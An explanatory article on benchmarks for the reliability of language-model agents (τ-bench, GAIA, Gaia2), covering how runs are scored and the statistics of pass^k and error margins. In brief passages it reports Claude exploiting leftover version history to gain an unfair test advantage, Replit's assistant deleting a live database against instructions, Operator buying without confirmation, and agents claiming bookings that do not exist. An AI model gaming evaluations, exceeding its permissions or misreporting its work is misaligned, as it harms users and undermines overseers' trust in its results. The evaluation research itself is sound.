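# Benchmarks for the reliability of language model agents in simulated environments

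## What these benchmarks test and what reliability means

A language model agent is a language model that uses tools to complete a task. It searches a database, opens a web page or runs code, reads the result, and chooses the next step. Companies use these agents for programming, office work and customer service. A benchmark for agents is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and developers use it to compare agents without testing them on real customers. The two most important benchmarks for studying reliability are GAIA, a collection of research questions with short factual answers, and τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), a simulated customer service desk.

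A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded, whereas reliability is roughly how much people can depend on the agent from one occasion to the next.

### One airline booking, from first message to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes the full record of a run, one complete attempt at a task, from the first message to the score. In this run, an agent using GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, has to book a flight.

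The model runs inside a scaffold, a program that passes the model its instructions, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The instructions contain the domain policy, the written rules of the fictional airline. The rules allow at most one travel certificate (a kind of voucher) per reservation and require the agent to list the booking details and get an explicit yes before making a booking. The agent can read or change the airline's database only through its tools. The database and tools together form the simulated environment, software that stands in for a real service and that developers can reset after each run.

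The customer, Mia Li, is a simulated user played by a second language model, which follows instructions that the agent cannot see. In these instructions, Mia wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on May 20, in economy, not before 11 a.m., preferably nonstop, and at the lowest price. She has three bags and wants no insurance. She would like to pay with two certificates or, if the airline takes only one, with the larger one and a particular credit card. She is supposed to mention only what the agent asks about.

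Mia asks for help with a flight to Seattle. The agent asks for her user ID, then for the trip type, date, cabin, passengers and insurance. It looks up her profile and finds a gold membership, certificates worth $100 and $250, and two credit cards. It searches for direct flights and offers the only two it finds, at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m. Mia turns them down as too early, revealing her 11 o'clock limit for the first time. The agent searches again and finds four routes through Atlanta. It drops the two that leave at 7 a.m. and offers the two evening ones, at $255 and $261. Mia takes the cheaper one and asks to use both certificates. The agent replies that the airline accepts only one, and proposes using the $250 certificate and charging the other $5 to a card. The agent calls the booking tool only after Mia agrees, and the booking is its only change to the database in the whole run. The simulated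 user then sends a stop marker, which ends the conversation.

A program scores the run with a final-state check, which compares the database at the end of the run with the answer key, the result recorded as correct in the benchmark. Here the correct result is one reservation on those two flights, with three bags and that split of the payment. The run passes because everything matches; a partial match would earn no credit. In tasks where the customer needs to learn something, such as a price, the program also checks the agent's messages for the right figure. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers by the AI developer Anthropic, gives the reason for checking the database rather than the agent's words: an agent can say it has booked a flight when no reservation exists.

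Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can pass the check even if the agent broke a rule, for instance by acting without asking for confirmation. In Mia's run, the agent did ask for confirmation, but it made two smaller mistakes. It never asked how many bags she had. It entered three, the free allowance for a gold member in economy, and Mia, who happened to have three, approved the summary. It also told her that the one-certificate limit existed "for safety reasons", a phrase the policy uses about a different rule. Neither mistake changed the score, but if Mia's instructions had given her one bag, entering three without asking would have failed the run unless the simulated user had caught the error.

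The score also depends on the scaffold and the test conditions, not just the model. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on one benchmark. If both ran in the same scaffold under the same conditions, the four-point gap is some evidence about the models themselves. But if each ran in a scaffold that its developers had tuned for it, the scores compare two complete systems, and the model that scored 58 may be the better one.

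### Why developers simulate

The main advantage of a simulated environment is that a task can be repeated from the same starting point. Every run of Mia's task begins with the same flights, prices and time (3 p.m. on May 15, 2024), so any difference in outcome comes from the language models, not the airline. Yao and colleagues ran each of their retail tasks more than 40 times with one model to find ambiguous instructions. Such repetition works only if the environment is fully reset between runs. Anthropic reports that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by examining the version history left by earlier runs.

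Runs are also cheap. In June 2024, one retail task cost about $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated user, and the scoring program adds almost nothing. Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity* that hiring people to play the customers at that scale would be expensive and slow.

An agent's mistakes in a simulated environment harm nobody. If it wrongly cancels a ticket in τ-bench, the next reset restores the ticket. Mistakes outside the simulation can't be reset this way, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton University, collects some examples. A coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

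Even harmless tasks are awkward to run on real websites, because an agent may fail them without making a mistake. *WebHarbor* (2026) reports on two benchmarks that use live sites. Bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, and changes to the sites had made 22% of the tasks in WebVoyager out of date.

### What the simulation assumes

The drawback of simulation is that every simulated part is someone's assumption about the world. Yao and colleagues chose the simplest data, tools and rules that would still be coherent. Their simulated airline has 300 flights between 20 cities, and its fares don't rise while a customer is deciding.

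Grading against an answer key assumes that each request has exactly one right outcome. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The customer would have been better off, but the run counted as a failure.

The boldest assumption in these benchmarks is probably that simulated users behave like real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) finds that simulated users ask more questions than people do and are more polite. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 real users with 31 simulated ones on τ-bench and concludes that the simulated ones create an "easy mode" that inflates success rates. The difference between results in a simulation and results with real people and systems is called the sim-to-real gap.

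Caban argues that such errors compound. Suppose a benchmark loses 30% of what it should measure through badly made tasks, 20% through an unrealistic user and 25% through faulty scoring. Then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 leaves at most 42% of the intended measurement. Caban presents this as a heuristic, and it is best taken as a warning, because the percentages are illustrative and the multiplication treats the three losses as independent. The calculation also doesn't show whether the errors raise or lower scores. An overly cooperative user raises them, while a wrong answer key can lower them, so a benchmark with both faults might produce a nearly correct score by accident.

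Zhu and colleagues compare a controlled benchmark to a wind tunnel. Engineers can trust a comparison between two wings tested in the same airflow, but they can't be sure the results will hold in weather they did not test. The analogy seems about right for τ-bench, whose scores are still worth using if readers check which conditions they cover.

### Simulation as a matter of degree

τ-bench is closed. Every fact the agent needs is in its instructions, in the database or in the simulated user's messages, and nothing it does reaches the outside world. GAIA sends agents to the live web. One of its questions asks for the actual enrollment in a clinical trial on acne patients from early 2018, as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health, and the answer is 90. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, preferred real sources because a closed environment may measure how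 well an agent has learned one particular set of tools.

GAIA still has no customer for the agent to talk to. The agent gets a written question, sometimes with a file attached, and on websites it only needs to click and read. Mialon and colleagues left out posting comments and booking meetings because they did not want to spam real sites, so the benchmark with the more realistic surroundings lacks the actions that can do the most damage. The live web also makes results harder to repeat, because a page can change or vanish after someone has written a question about it. The GAIA team expected their benchmark to decay for this reason. *Weblica* (2026) describes the same trade-off across web benchmarks generally: tests on live sites are hard to reproduce, while tests on self-hosted sites are reproducible but have a sim-to-real gap.

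*WebHarbor* takes an intermediate approach, providing offline copies of 153 real websites that developers can reset and on which agents can log in, book and buy. In a pilot with 26 sites, 14 copies had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing. The project had human reviewers work through every task and send defects back for repair. A copy that seems to work can still contain a shortcut that the real site lacks, or display the answer where the agent will come across it by chance.

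### Average success and reliability

Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time on a benchmark of 100 tasks. The steady agent solves the same 60 tasks every time and fails the same 40. The erratic agent has a 60% chance on every task, every time. One pass through the benchmark gives both a score of about 60, and nothing in that number separates them. Five passes do. The steady agent still has 60 tasks with a perfect record, while the erratic agent can expect a perfect record on about 8. (The usual measure of this is pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed.)

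An airline could use the steady agent. Testing would show which requests it gets wrong, perhaps group bookings and partly flown trips, and the airline could send those to human staff. Engineers could also look for the cause, since they can reproduce the error every time. The erratic agent may fail tomorrow on a request that it handled correctly in testing, so somebody has to check every booking, and the agent saves little work. Trying again helps only if someone notices that the first attempt failed, and it does not reverse a refund that the first attempt paid out. Rabanser and colleagues, who discuss the same 60% case, call the steady kind of agent "far more manageable".

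The example slightly overstates the steady agent's advantage, because real customers will bring new requests rather than the 100 benchmark tasks. The airline can work around the 40 failures only if they share a feature that staff or software can recognize in advance. If they don't, the steady agent will look much like the erratic one on new requests.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still matters because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They accept that it would stop mattering for an agent that never fails, since that agent would be perfectly consistent. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the threshold for unsupervised high-stakes work somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% success, though this range is a judgment, not a measurement. How much reliability a job needs depends heavily on whether a person checks the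 output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

### Four dimensions from safety engineering

In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet apply to agents. It is often unclear what counts as a failure (an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route), nobody can list in advance the requests an agent will meet, and the software around it keeps changing. They looked instead at practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car making, and found four concerns common to all of them.

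Consistency is whether the agent behaves alike when the same task comes up again. An agent that approves a refund on three attempts and denies it on two, with the same request and the same policy, lacks it. (In a brainstorming tool, some inconsistency is welcome.)

Robustness is the extent to which an agent still succeeds when the circumstances change but the task does not. A customer who asks for a flight on "Friday AM" should get the same one as a customer who asks for "Friday morning", and if a search times out, the agent should try again rather than invent a result.

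Predictability is whether the agent can recognize when it is likely to fail. If an agent reports 90% confidence but is right only 55% of the time, its confidence doesn't help users decide what to check.

Safety concerns how much damage an agent's mistakes do. A file put in the wrong folder takes a few seconds to move back, while documents permanently deleted from a shared drive may be impossible to recover.

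"Safety" here means only that an agent's ordinary mistakes do limited damage. It does not cover deliberate attacks or whether the agent has acceptable aims, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended. A success rate does not measure even this narrow kind of safety. Two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks get the same score, even if one misnames folders when it fails and the other deletes them.

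## Counting repeated successes and the uncertainty in the counts

When an agent runs the same task k times, pass@k is the chance that at least one run succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Both equal the ordinary success rate when k is 1, but pass@k rises and pass^k falls as k grows.

pass@k comes from code generation, where a programmer can ask for ten versions of a program, run the tests on each and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where each customer gets one attempt and has no tests to run.

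Suppose an agent's true success rate on a task is p and its runs are independent. Then pass^k for that task is p^k, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks. Developers don't know p, only that the agent succeeded in c of n runs. The obvious estimate of pass^k, (c/n)^k, is too high on average when k > 1.

### Estimates from a few runs

Take a task that an agent ran eight times with six successes. The obvious estimate of pass^4 is 6/8 raised to the fourth power, which is 0.32. The standard estimate uses groups of runs instead. There are 70 ways to pick four runs out of eight, and 15 of those groups contain only successes, so the estimate is 15/70, or 0.21. Writing C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the general formulas are:

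- pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c,k) / C(n,k)
- pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

The pass@k estimate is 1 minus the share of groups of k runs in which every run failed. With only two failures in eight runs, no group of four can consist entirely of failures, so the pass@4 estimate is 1.

These estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average over many repetitions of the whole experiment. Any four distinct runs are separate attempts, so the chance that all four succeed is exactly p^4. The estimate is an average over 70 such groups, so its expected value is also p^4. The groups overlap, which affects how noisy the estimate is but does not bias it. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power amounts to drawing four runs with replacement, so one successful run can count several times. Without replacement, the chance of drawing another success drops each time,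 giving 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5 = 0.21.

A coin-flip agent (p = 0.5) with two runs and k = 2 illustrates the bias. Its true pass^2 is 0.25, and it gets zero, one or two successes with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Squaring the observed success rate gives 0, 0.25 or 1, with an expected value of 0.375, while the group method gives 0, 0 or 1, with an expected value of 0.25. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that the bias arises in general because raising to a power is a convex operation, so a lucky count raises the result by more than an equally unlucky count lowers it.

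An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy, especially when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents that retrieve information, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs and reports its pass^8 as 2.2% (1/45). Nine successes would have given 20%, and ten would have given 100%. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, its true pass^8 is about 17%. The estimate is near that value only when the agent succeeds exactly nine times, which happens in about 27% of experiments. A precise estimate of pass^8 therefore requires many more than eight runs per task, or many tasks to average over. With fewer than eight runs per task, the group method cannot estimate pass^8 at all.

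### Why average success is not enough

The steady agent, which always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks, has a pass^8 of 0.60. The erratic agent, which has a 60% chance on every task, has a pass^8 of 0.6^8, or 0.017. The order reverses on pass@8, where the steady agent scores 0.60 and the erratic one scores 0.999. A programmer who can test eight attempts and keep the best should prefer the erratic agent.

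Average success therefore does not determine pass^k, but an agent with average success m must have a pass^k between m^k and m. It equals m^k when every task has the same success rate, and m when the agent either always or never solves each task. Most real agents fall in between. For example, GPT-4o averaged about 61% on τ-bench's retail tasks in 2024, so its pass^8 could have been anywhere from 2% to 61%, and the measured value was about 25%.

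Raising each task's observed success rate to the kth power overstates pass^k, while raising the benchmark's overall average to the kth power usually understates it.

Milletarì and Kundu show what pass@k and pass^k can add to an average success rate. They compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training on ThinkingBox, a benchmark of about 500 business tasks. The training raised the average success rate in all five business areas, by between 4 and 15 points. But the difference between the two versions was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost vanished at pass@20, while the estimates of pass^k rose. Most likely, the training made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve but enabled it to solve few new ones. Even so, 28 of the 104 banking tasks had a lower success rate after training.

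### Outcome consistency

pass^k mixes capability with consistency, since an agent can have a low pass^8 because it is erratic or because it always fails. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of consistency alone. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by that peak and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent scores 0.04.

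The formula treats failure and success alike, so an agent that fails every task every time scores a perfect 1. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 50%, its score falls from 0.64 to 0, although almost any customer would prefer the improved version. The measure is therefore informative only alongside a success rate.

The consistency estimate also has a small-sample bias. Developers have to use the observed success rate in place of the true rate p, and chance puts the observed rate further from one half, on average, than the true rate is. For n runs, the expected estimate is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/n. With p = 0.6 and five runs, this is 0.04 + 0.192, or about 0.23, nearly six times the true value of 0.04. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the true consistency is 0, but the expected estimate from five runs is 0.20.

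Rabanser and colleagues use five runs per task and say that their formula uses the biased variance. Readers can correct for the bias on average by multiplying the five-run score by 5, subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. The bias shouldn't change the ranking of agents with the same number of runs, but it shrinks the gaps between their scores by a fifth. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs are not directly comparable.

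### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally choosing at random among the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory every run is identical.

In practice, runs still differ. Servers process requests in batches, and changes in batch size or hardware alter the rounding errors in the calculation. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the runs then diverge.

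Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs, using 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. They tested three models in two scaffolds, at zero and nonzero temperature, and ran the whole benchmark ten times in each configuration. Scores from single passes by the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, lowering the temperature from its usual setting to zero in the same scaffold reduced the average score from 31.4% to 20.4% but left the standard deviation at 1.0 point.

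In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical in both runs. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run assumed which file it needed and later put the new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this tests a different version of the model and can make the score less precise. At temperature zero, a model's accuracy on a true-or-false question may go from 60% to 100%, or from 40% to 0%. This removes the randomness within each question but increases the differences between questions, which repeating the questions cannot average out. Rabanser and colleagues use temperature zero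 where a model allows it, and acknowledge that this may overestimate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to perform best.

The simulated user is another source of variation in τ-bench. A failed run may have started with an unlucky choice of words by either the agent or the simulated user. Because pass^k measures the two together, a developer has to read the conversations to see which one was responsible.

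Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, add less visible sources of variation, including rate limits on outside services, rules for retrying after an error, and scoring programs that accept approximate matches. In their tests on GAIA, they counted any question that took longer than 120 seconds as wrong, so a slow server could turn a correct answer into a failure.

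### Margins of error and what more runs can repair

The choice of tasks is often the largest source of uncertainty. Miller suggests treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from all the questions its authors might have written. If an agent attempts each of n tasks once and succeeds at rate s, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, so a score of 50% has a margin of about 14 points. Rabanser and colleagues kept only 26 of those tasks after an audit found errors in the rest. With 26 tasks, the margin is about 19 points, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true rate from 31% to 69%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 384 tasks.

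Comparisons between agents can be more precise than this, because both agents usually face the same tasks. Miller recommends taking the difference between their scores on each task and averaging the differences. If the two agents tend to find the same tasks hard, much of the uncertainty from the choice of tasks cancels out.

Repeating the tasks helps only with some of the error. The framework that Milletarì and Kundu published in November 2026 separates three levels: the scenario (a set of tools and starting data, such as a retail desk), the tasks within it, and the runs of each task. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average score is

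(variance between tasks + average variance within a task / N) / M

where the variance between tasks refers to their true success rates, and the variance within a task is p(1 − p). More runs shrink only the second term. More tasks shrink both. The same reasoning applies one level up, from scenarios to the whole benchmark.

How much the repeats help therefore depends on the agent. The table gives the 95% margin, in percentage points, for three agents that all average 50%.

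| Success rate on each task | 26 tasks, 1 run | 26 tasks, 5 runs | 26 tasks, unlimited runs | 50 tasks, 1 run | 50 tasks, 5 runs | 50 tasks, unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% or 100% | 19 | 19 | 19 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 19 | 13 | 11 | 14 | 9 | 8 |
| 50% on every task | 19 | 9 | 0 | 14 | 6 | 0 |

These margins apply to estimates of how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. If the question is only how well it does on these 26 tasks, enough runs can make the error arbitrarily small. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate this second kind of error, which covers only the noise between runs on the same tasks. They find that detecting a 2-point improvement on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified takes about nine passes through the benchmark per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

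A common mistake is to count every run as if it were a new task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and got an average of 48%. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Grouping them by task gave 7.3, almost three times as much, and the gap widened with more runs. Mustahsan and colleagues include the mistaken formula in their recommendations, although they warn against this kind of pooling elsewhere in the paper. In their own data, GPT-5 with web search averaged 44% on GAIA's 26 hardest questions, with 64 runs per question. The pooled formula gives a margin of error of about 2 points, while grouping the runs by question gives about 15.

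For a fixed number of runs, running many tasks a few times gives a more precise estimate of average success than running a few tasks many times. Mustahsan and colleagues work out a case with 400 runs in which 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. Estimating pass^8, however, requires at least eight runs of every task, so a benchmark meant to measure reliability has to use some of its runs to repeat tasks.

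Milletarì and Kundu point out that more runs cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. They also cannot correct a wrong answer key, which will fail a good agent in every run. A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks. An agent with a true success rate of 80% on a task will pass five runs out of five about a third of the time. To support a claim of 99.9% success with 95% confidence, an agent needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure, far more than the 400 from running 50 tasks eight times.

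### Repeat runs of professional tasks

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether recorded benchmark passes would recur when the tasks were repeated. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks that programs grade as pass, partial or fail. The model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them all five times.

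This makes its pass@5 about 28%, its average success 19% and its pass^5 14%. These percentages imply that the 12 inconsistent tasks passed on 24 of their 60 runs, or 40%. A leaderboard based on one run per task would show about five of these tasks as solved, and a repeat would probably show a different five.

Most of the variation in the scores came from differences between tasks (a variance of 0.143, compared with 0.040 within tasks). The noise across repeats was concentrated in the tasks that changed grade, which had a standard deviation of 0.350, compared with 0.007 for the median task. This is fairly good news for developers because a few repeats can identify many of the unstable tasks.

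In the first set of runs, 22 of the 87 tasks (25%) changed grade at least once. Sediqin and colleagues then ran 50 of those tasks five more times each under the same configuration, and 23 (46%) changed grade, compared with the 13 or so expected from the first set. They conclude that a verdict based on five runs is only a sample. The difference may be due to chance or to an unnoticed change in the model's servers or the environment between the two sets.

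Of the same 50 tasks, 18% changed grade for GPT-5.6 Sol, 22% for Claude Opus 5 and 38% for the newer Claude Opus 5.5. The margins of error for the two Opus models overlap, and Opus 5.5 was steadier than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Across five models on Terminal-Bench, 68 of 180 recorded passes failed in at least one of the five runs.

For every model, the recorded passes that changed grade had scored higher on average than their repeats. Selection explains part of this difference, because a task that starts with a full pass can only change to a lower grade. The difference is still a reason to give less weight to a leaderboard entry based on one good run.

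### One task repeated and a stream of customers

*AgentWorld* describes pass^8 as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. This is true only if all eight bring the same task. If each user brings a separate request, drawn at random from a mix on which the agent averages 60%, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.6^8, or 0.017, for both the steady agent and the erratic one. The average success rate is enough to calculate this chance, and the steady agent's pass^8 of 0.60 would be far too high an estimate of it.

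pass^k matters when the same request keeps coming back. If an airline cancels a flight, a hundred passengers may ask for the same refund within an hour. The steady agent will serve either all of them or none, while the erratic agent will serve about 60 and give the other 40 a different answer to the same question.

In repeated runs of a τ-bench task, the simulated customer has the same instructions, personality and account, and only the conversation varies. Real passengers with the same need have different accounts, and they forget or misremember different things. Pass^k therefore probably overstates how consistently an agent would treat real passengers.

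Runs of one task may not be independent either. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) notes that they can share hidden conditions, such as the wording of the prompt template or the state of a cache, and shows that pass^k is then at least as high as the average success rate to the power k. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on good days and 30% on bad days, and the two are equally common. Its average success rate is 60%, but its pass^8 is 0.43 on a good day and almost zero on a bad one. A developer who does all eight runs in one afternoon will sample only one kind of day, so it is worth spreading the runs over several days.

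An agent's success rate also depends on the mix of requests it receives. Benchmarks usually give every task equal weight, but some requests are much more common than others. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. With equal weights it scores 50%, but if three quarters of requests are for the harder task, its real success rate is 35%. A company with good records of its own requests could reweight the tasks to match. Rabanser and colleagues point out that agents that take open-ended requests have no fixed mix to match.

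## General assistant tests: GAIA and Gaia2

GAIA tests whether an agent can find facts and combine them into a short answer. Gaia2, which several of the same researchers built at Meta, gives the agent a simulated phone. The agent has to change things on the phone as well as look them up, and messages arrive while it works.

### How GAIA works

Mialon and colleagues wrote 466 questions that people find simple but tedious. They published the answers to about 165 for developers and withheld the answers to the other 300 or so for a public leaderboard. By the annotators' count, 355 questions require web browsing, 154 require writing code, and 138 involve images, audio or video.

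The questions come in three levels, based on how many steps and tools the annotators needed to solve them. Level 1 questions took at most about five steps and one tool. Level 2 questions took roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools, and Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools.

One Level 3 question starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for January 21, 2006, in which one astronaut appears much smaller than another. It asks which member of the smaller astronaut's NASA group had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, excluding members who never went to space, and how many minutes that was. An agent has to find the picture, identify the smaller astronaut, and look up that person's group. It then has to find each member's total time in space, pick the lowest nonzero total, convert it to minutes, and give the answer in the requested form, "White;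 5876".

Each of these steps is easy, but a mistake in any one usually makes the final answer wrong, and GAIA gives no partial credit. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and never catches its own errors, it will answer only about 60% of ten-step questions correctly (0.95^10).

A program compares the final answer with the answer key and allows for small differences in format. In one example, GPT-4 added up a restaurant chain's food sales from a spreadsheet and answered "$89706.00", which counted as correct even though the key has no dollar sign. The program does not check how the agent reached its answer. GPT-4 without any tools solved some of the browsing questions, mostly because it had memorized the facts that the annotators looked up.

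### GAIA scores from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, the annotators who checked GAIA's questions answered 92% of them correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. The annotators took about 6 minutes on the simplest questions and 17 on the most complex. The researchers chose the plugins by hand to suit each question, which favored GPT-4, but it still solved no Level 3 questions.

The gap between AI systems and the human annotators has since closed. On the official *GAIA Leaderboard*, a system from CustomGPT.ai dated June 3, 2026 scored 93.4% on the withheld questions, including 87.8% at Level 3. With 300 questions, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the system is level with the human annotators rather than ahead of them. The leaderboard no longer accepts results on the public questions because its maintainers consider them "no longer informative".

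The leaderboard also shows only each system's best run, which can flatter an erratic agent. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) reports eight runs of a small model, Qwen3-8B, after training on example solutions. It averaged 41.6%, but its best run reached 47.6%, and it solved 71.8% of the questions at least once. Mialon and colleagues describe GAIA as robust to the randomness of text generation because only the final answer counts. This is true of the scoring, but random differences between runs still change which questions an agent gets right. (The effect should be smaller for a system that scores above 90%, because few of its results can vary.)

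The scaffold can matter more than the model. *GAIA Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by Princeton University, lists two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 165 public questions, both with the same high reasoning setting. The model scored 64.2% in Princeton's own scaffold and 35.8% in another, at a similar total cost ($122 and $114). Each figure comes from one run, but a 28-point gap is too large to be noise.

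Even giving every model the same tools can take extra work. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), Gemini could combine Google's built-in search with the other tools only after the testing software was patched.

*Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) reports that the best general-purpose agent on Princeton's leaderboard had reached 74.6% by October 2026. A newer agent in the same paper scored 76.4% on the public questions but 59.5% on an augmented version of GAIA with 378 tasks. Most of the difference was in the easier levels. The agent's Level 1 score fell from 86.8% to 62.0%, while its Level 3 score stayed at about 58%. The drop is a reason to doubt that scores on the public questions carry over to new ones, although the augmented tasks may just be harder. A browsing agent may also find the public answers online, a risk that *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) acknowledges and checks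 for in its own runs.

### What GAIA omits and why repeated tests drift

A GAIA agent only finds and combines information, so a wrong answer can mislead someone but cannot cancel a flight or message the wrong person. The agent has no domain policy to follow, and it should not need to ask a user anything, because the annotators tried to remove every ambiguity from the questions. A high score is therefore good evidence about a research assistant but weak evidence about an agent that issues refunds.

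The annotators tried to protect the questions against changes on the web by putting dates in them. One question shows a pint of ice cream and asks how its butterfat content compares with US federal standards "as reported by Wikipedia in 2020". The date fixes the right answer, but the agent may have to search the page's history for the 2020 version to find it, and other sites may keep no history.

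If 8 of the 165 public questions lose a page that the agent needs, the highest achievable score drops to about 95%, and an unchanged agent can score up to 5 points lower when a developer repeats the test. Changes to the web can also raise scores, such as when someone publishes a page that collects the facts a question asks for. The agent's tools change too. During the original tests in 2023, plugins for GPT-4 often changed or disappeared from the store, and its official search tool was temporarily unavailable.

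Drift has little effect on comparisons between runs from the same week, since they all use nearly the same web. It matters when a developer compares a new model's score with one from a year ago. The best remedy is to rerun the old model alongside the new one, if the provider still offers the old model. Mialon and colleagues suggest replacing broken questions each year, which would keep the benchmark usable but make new scores harder to compare with old ones.

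### Gaia2's simulated phone

Gaia2 avoids the live web. It runs on Agents Research Environments, a platform that Meta released in September 2025 and introduced in *ARE* (2025).

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated phone with 12 apps, including email, chat, a calendar, shopping and cabs. The agent has 101 tools for using them. The phone's contents come in ten versions, each built around a fictional owner, such as a retired French physics professor. A language model wrote most of the contents. Each version contains 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, so an agent usually has to search for what it needs rather than read everything.

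Events can happen on the phone without the agent doing anything. In one example, the user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from their mother. The agent sends her a chat message and reports back. The user then asks it to forward the password to their father as soon as it arrives. The agent starts looking for her reply in the chat app, but she answers by email. The agent gets a notification about the email and has to abandon its search, open the email and forward the password. In τ-bench, by contrast, the simulated world doesn't change on its own while the agent works.

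By default, the agent gets notifications about new emails, messages and calendar changes, but not about minor events such as new products in the shop. It can still find those by opening the app.

If the model takes 40 seconds to choose an action, 40 seconds pass on the phone, and a friend may have replied in the meantime. The software pauses the simulation during each response, then moves the phone's clock forward by the time the response took, so failed requests to the model's server don't count against the agent. An agent with nothing to do can call a waiting tool that skips to the next event, so a task that covers several hours can finish in minutes.

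### How Gaia2 checks the agent's actions

Gaia2's verifier checks every action that changes something and ignores actions that only read information. The answer key for each task is the smallest set of changes that completes it and the order in which they must happen.

The verifier first counts how often the agent used each tool that makes changes, and a single extra or missing email fails the run. It then matches each expected action to one of the agent's actions. Details such as an email's ID must be identical, while a language model judges whether the text of a message is close enough. The verifier also checks that the agent took actions in the required order. In tasks with a deadline, an action may come up to 5 seconds before the expected time or up to 25 seconds after it.

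Froger and colleagues tested the verifier on 450 runs that people had labeled as successes or failures. It matched their labels on 98% of the runs, and 99% of the runs it passed were real successes. When the same language model judged whole runs by itself, only 53% of the runs it passed were real successes.

This check is stricter than the final-state check in τ-bench. An agent that puts an appointment on the wrong day and then corrects it fails the run, even though the final calendar is right. Froger and colleagues defend this on safety grounds, since it separates agents that get things right the first time from those that need a correction. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) object that counting actions penalizes harmless corrections and makes agents look worse than they are. The right choice seems to depend on the action, since a calendar entry is easy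 to fix but an email sent to the wrong person can't be recalled.

The verifier also accepts only one set of changes as correct, so an agent that uses the Messages app when the answer key uses the Chats app will fail. Annotators tried to prevent unfair failures by wording each task precisely. One annotator wrote the task and a solution, two others solved it without seeing earlier solutions, and a fourth compared all three. The researchers also checked the tasks that no model solved and found that some were broken.

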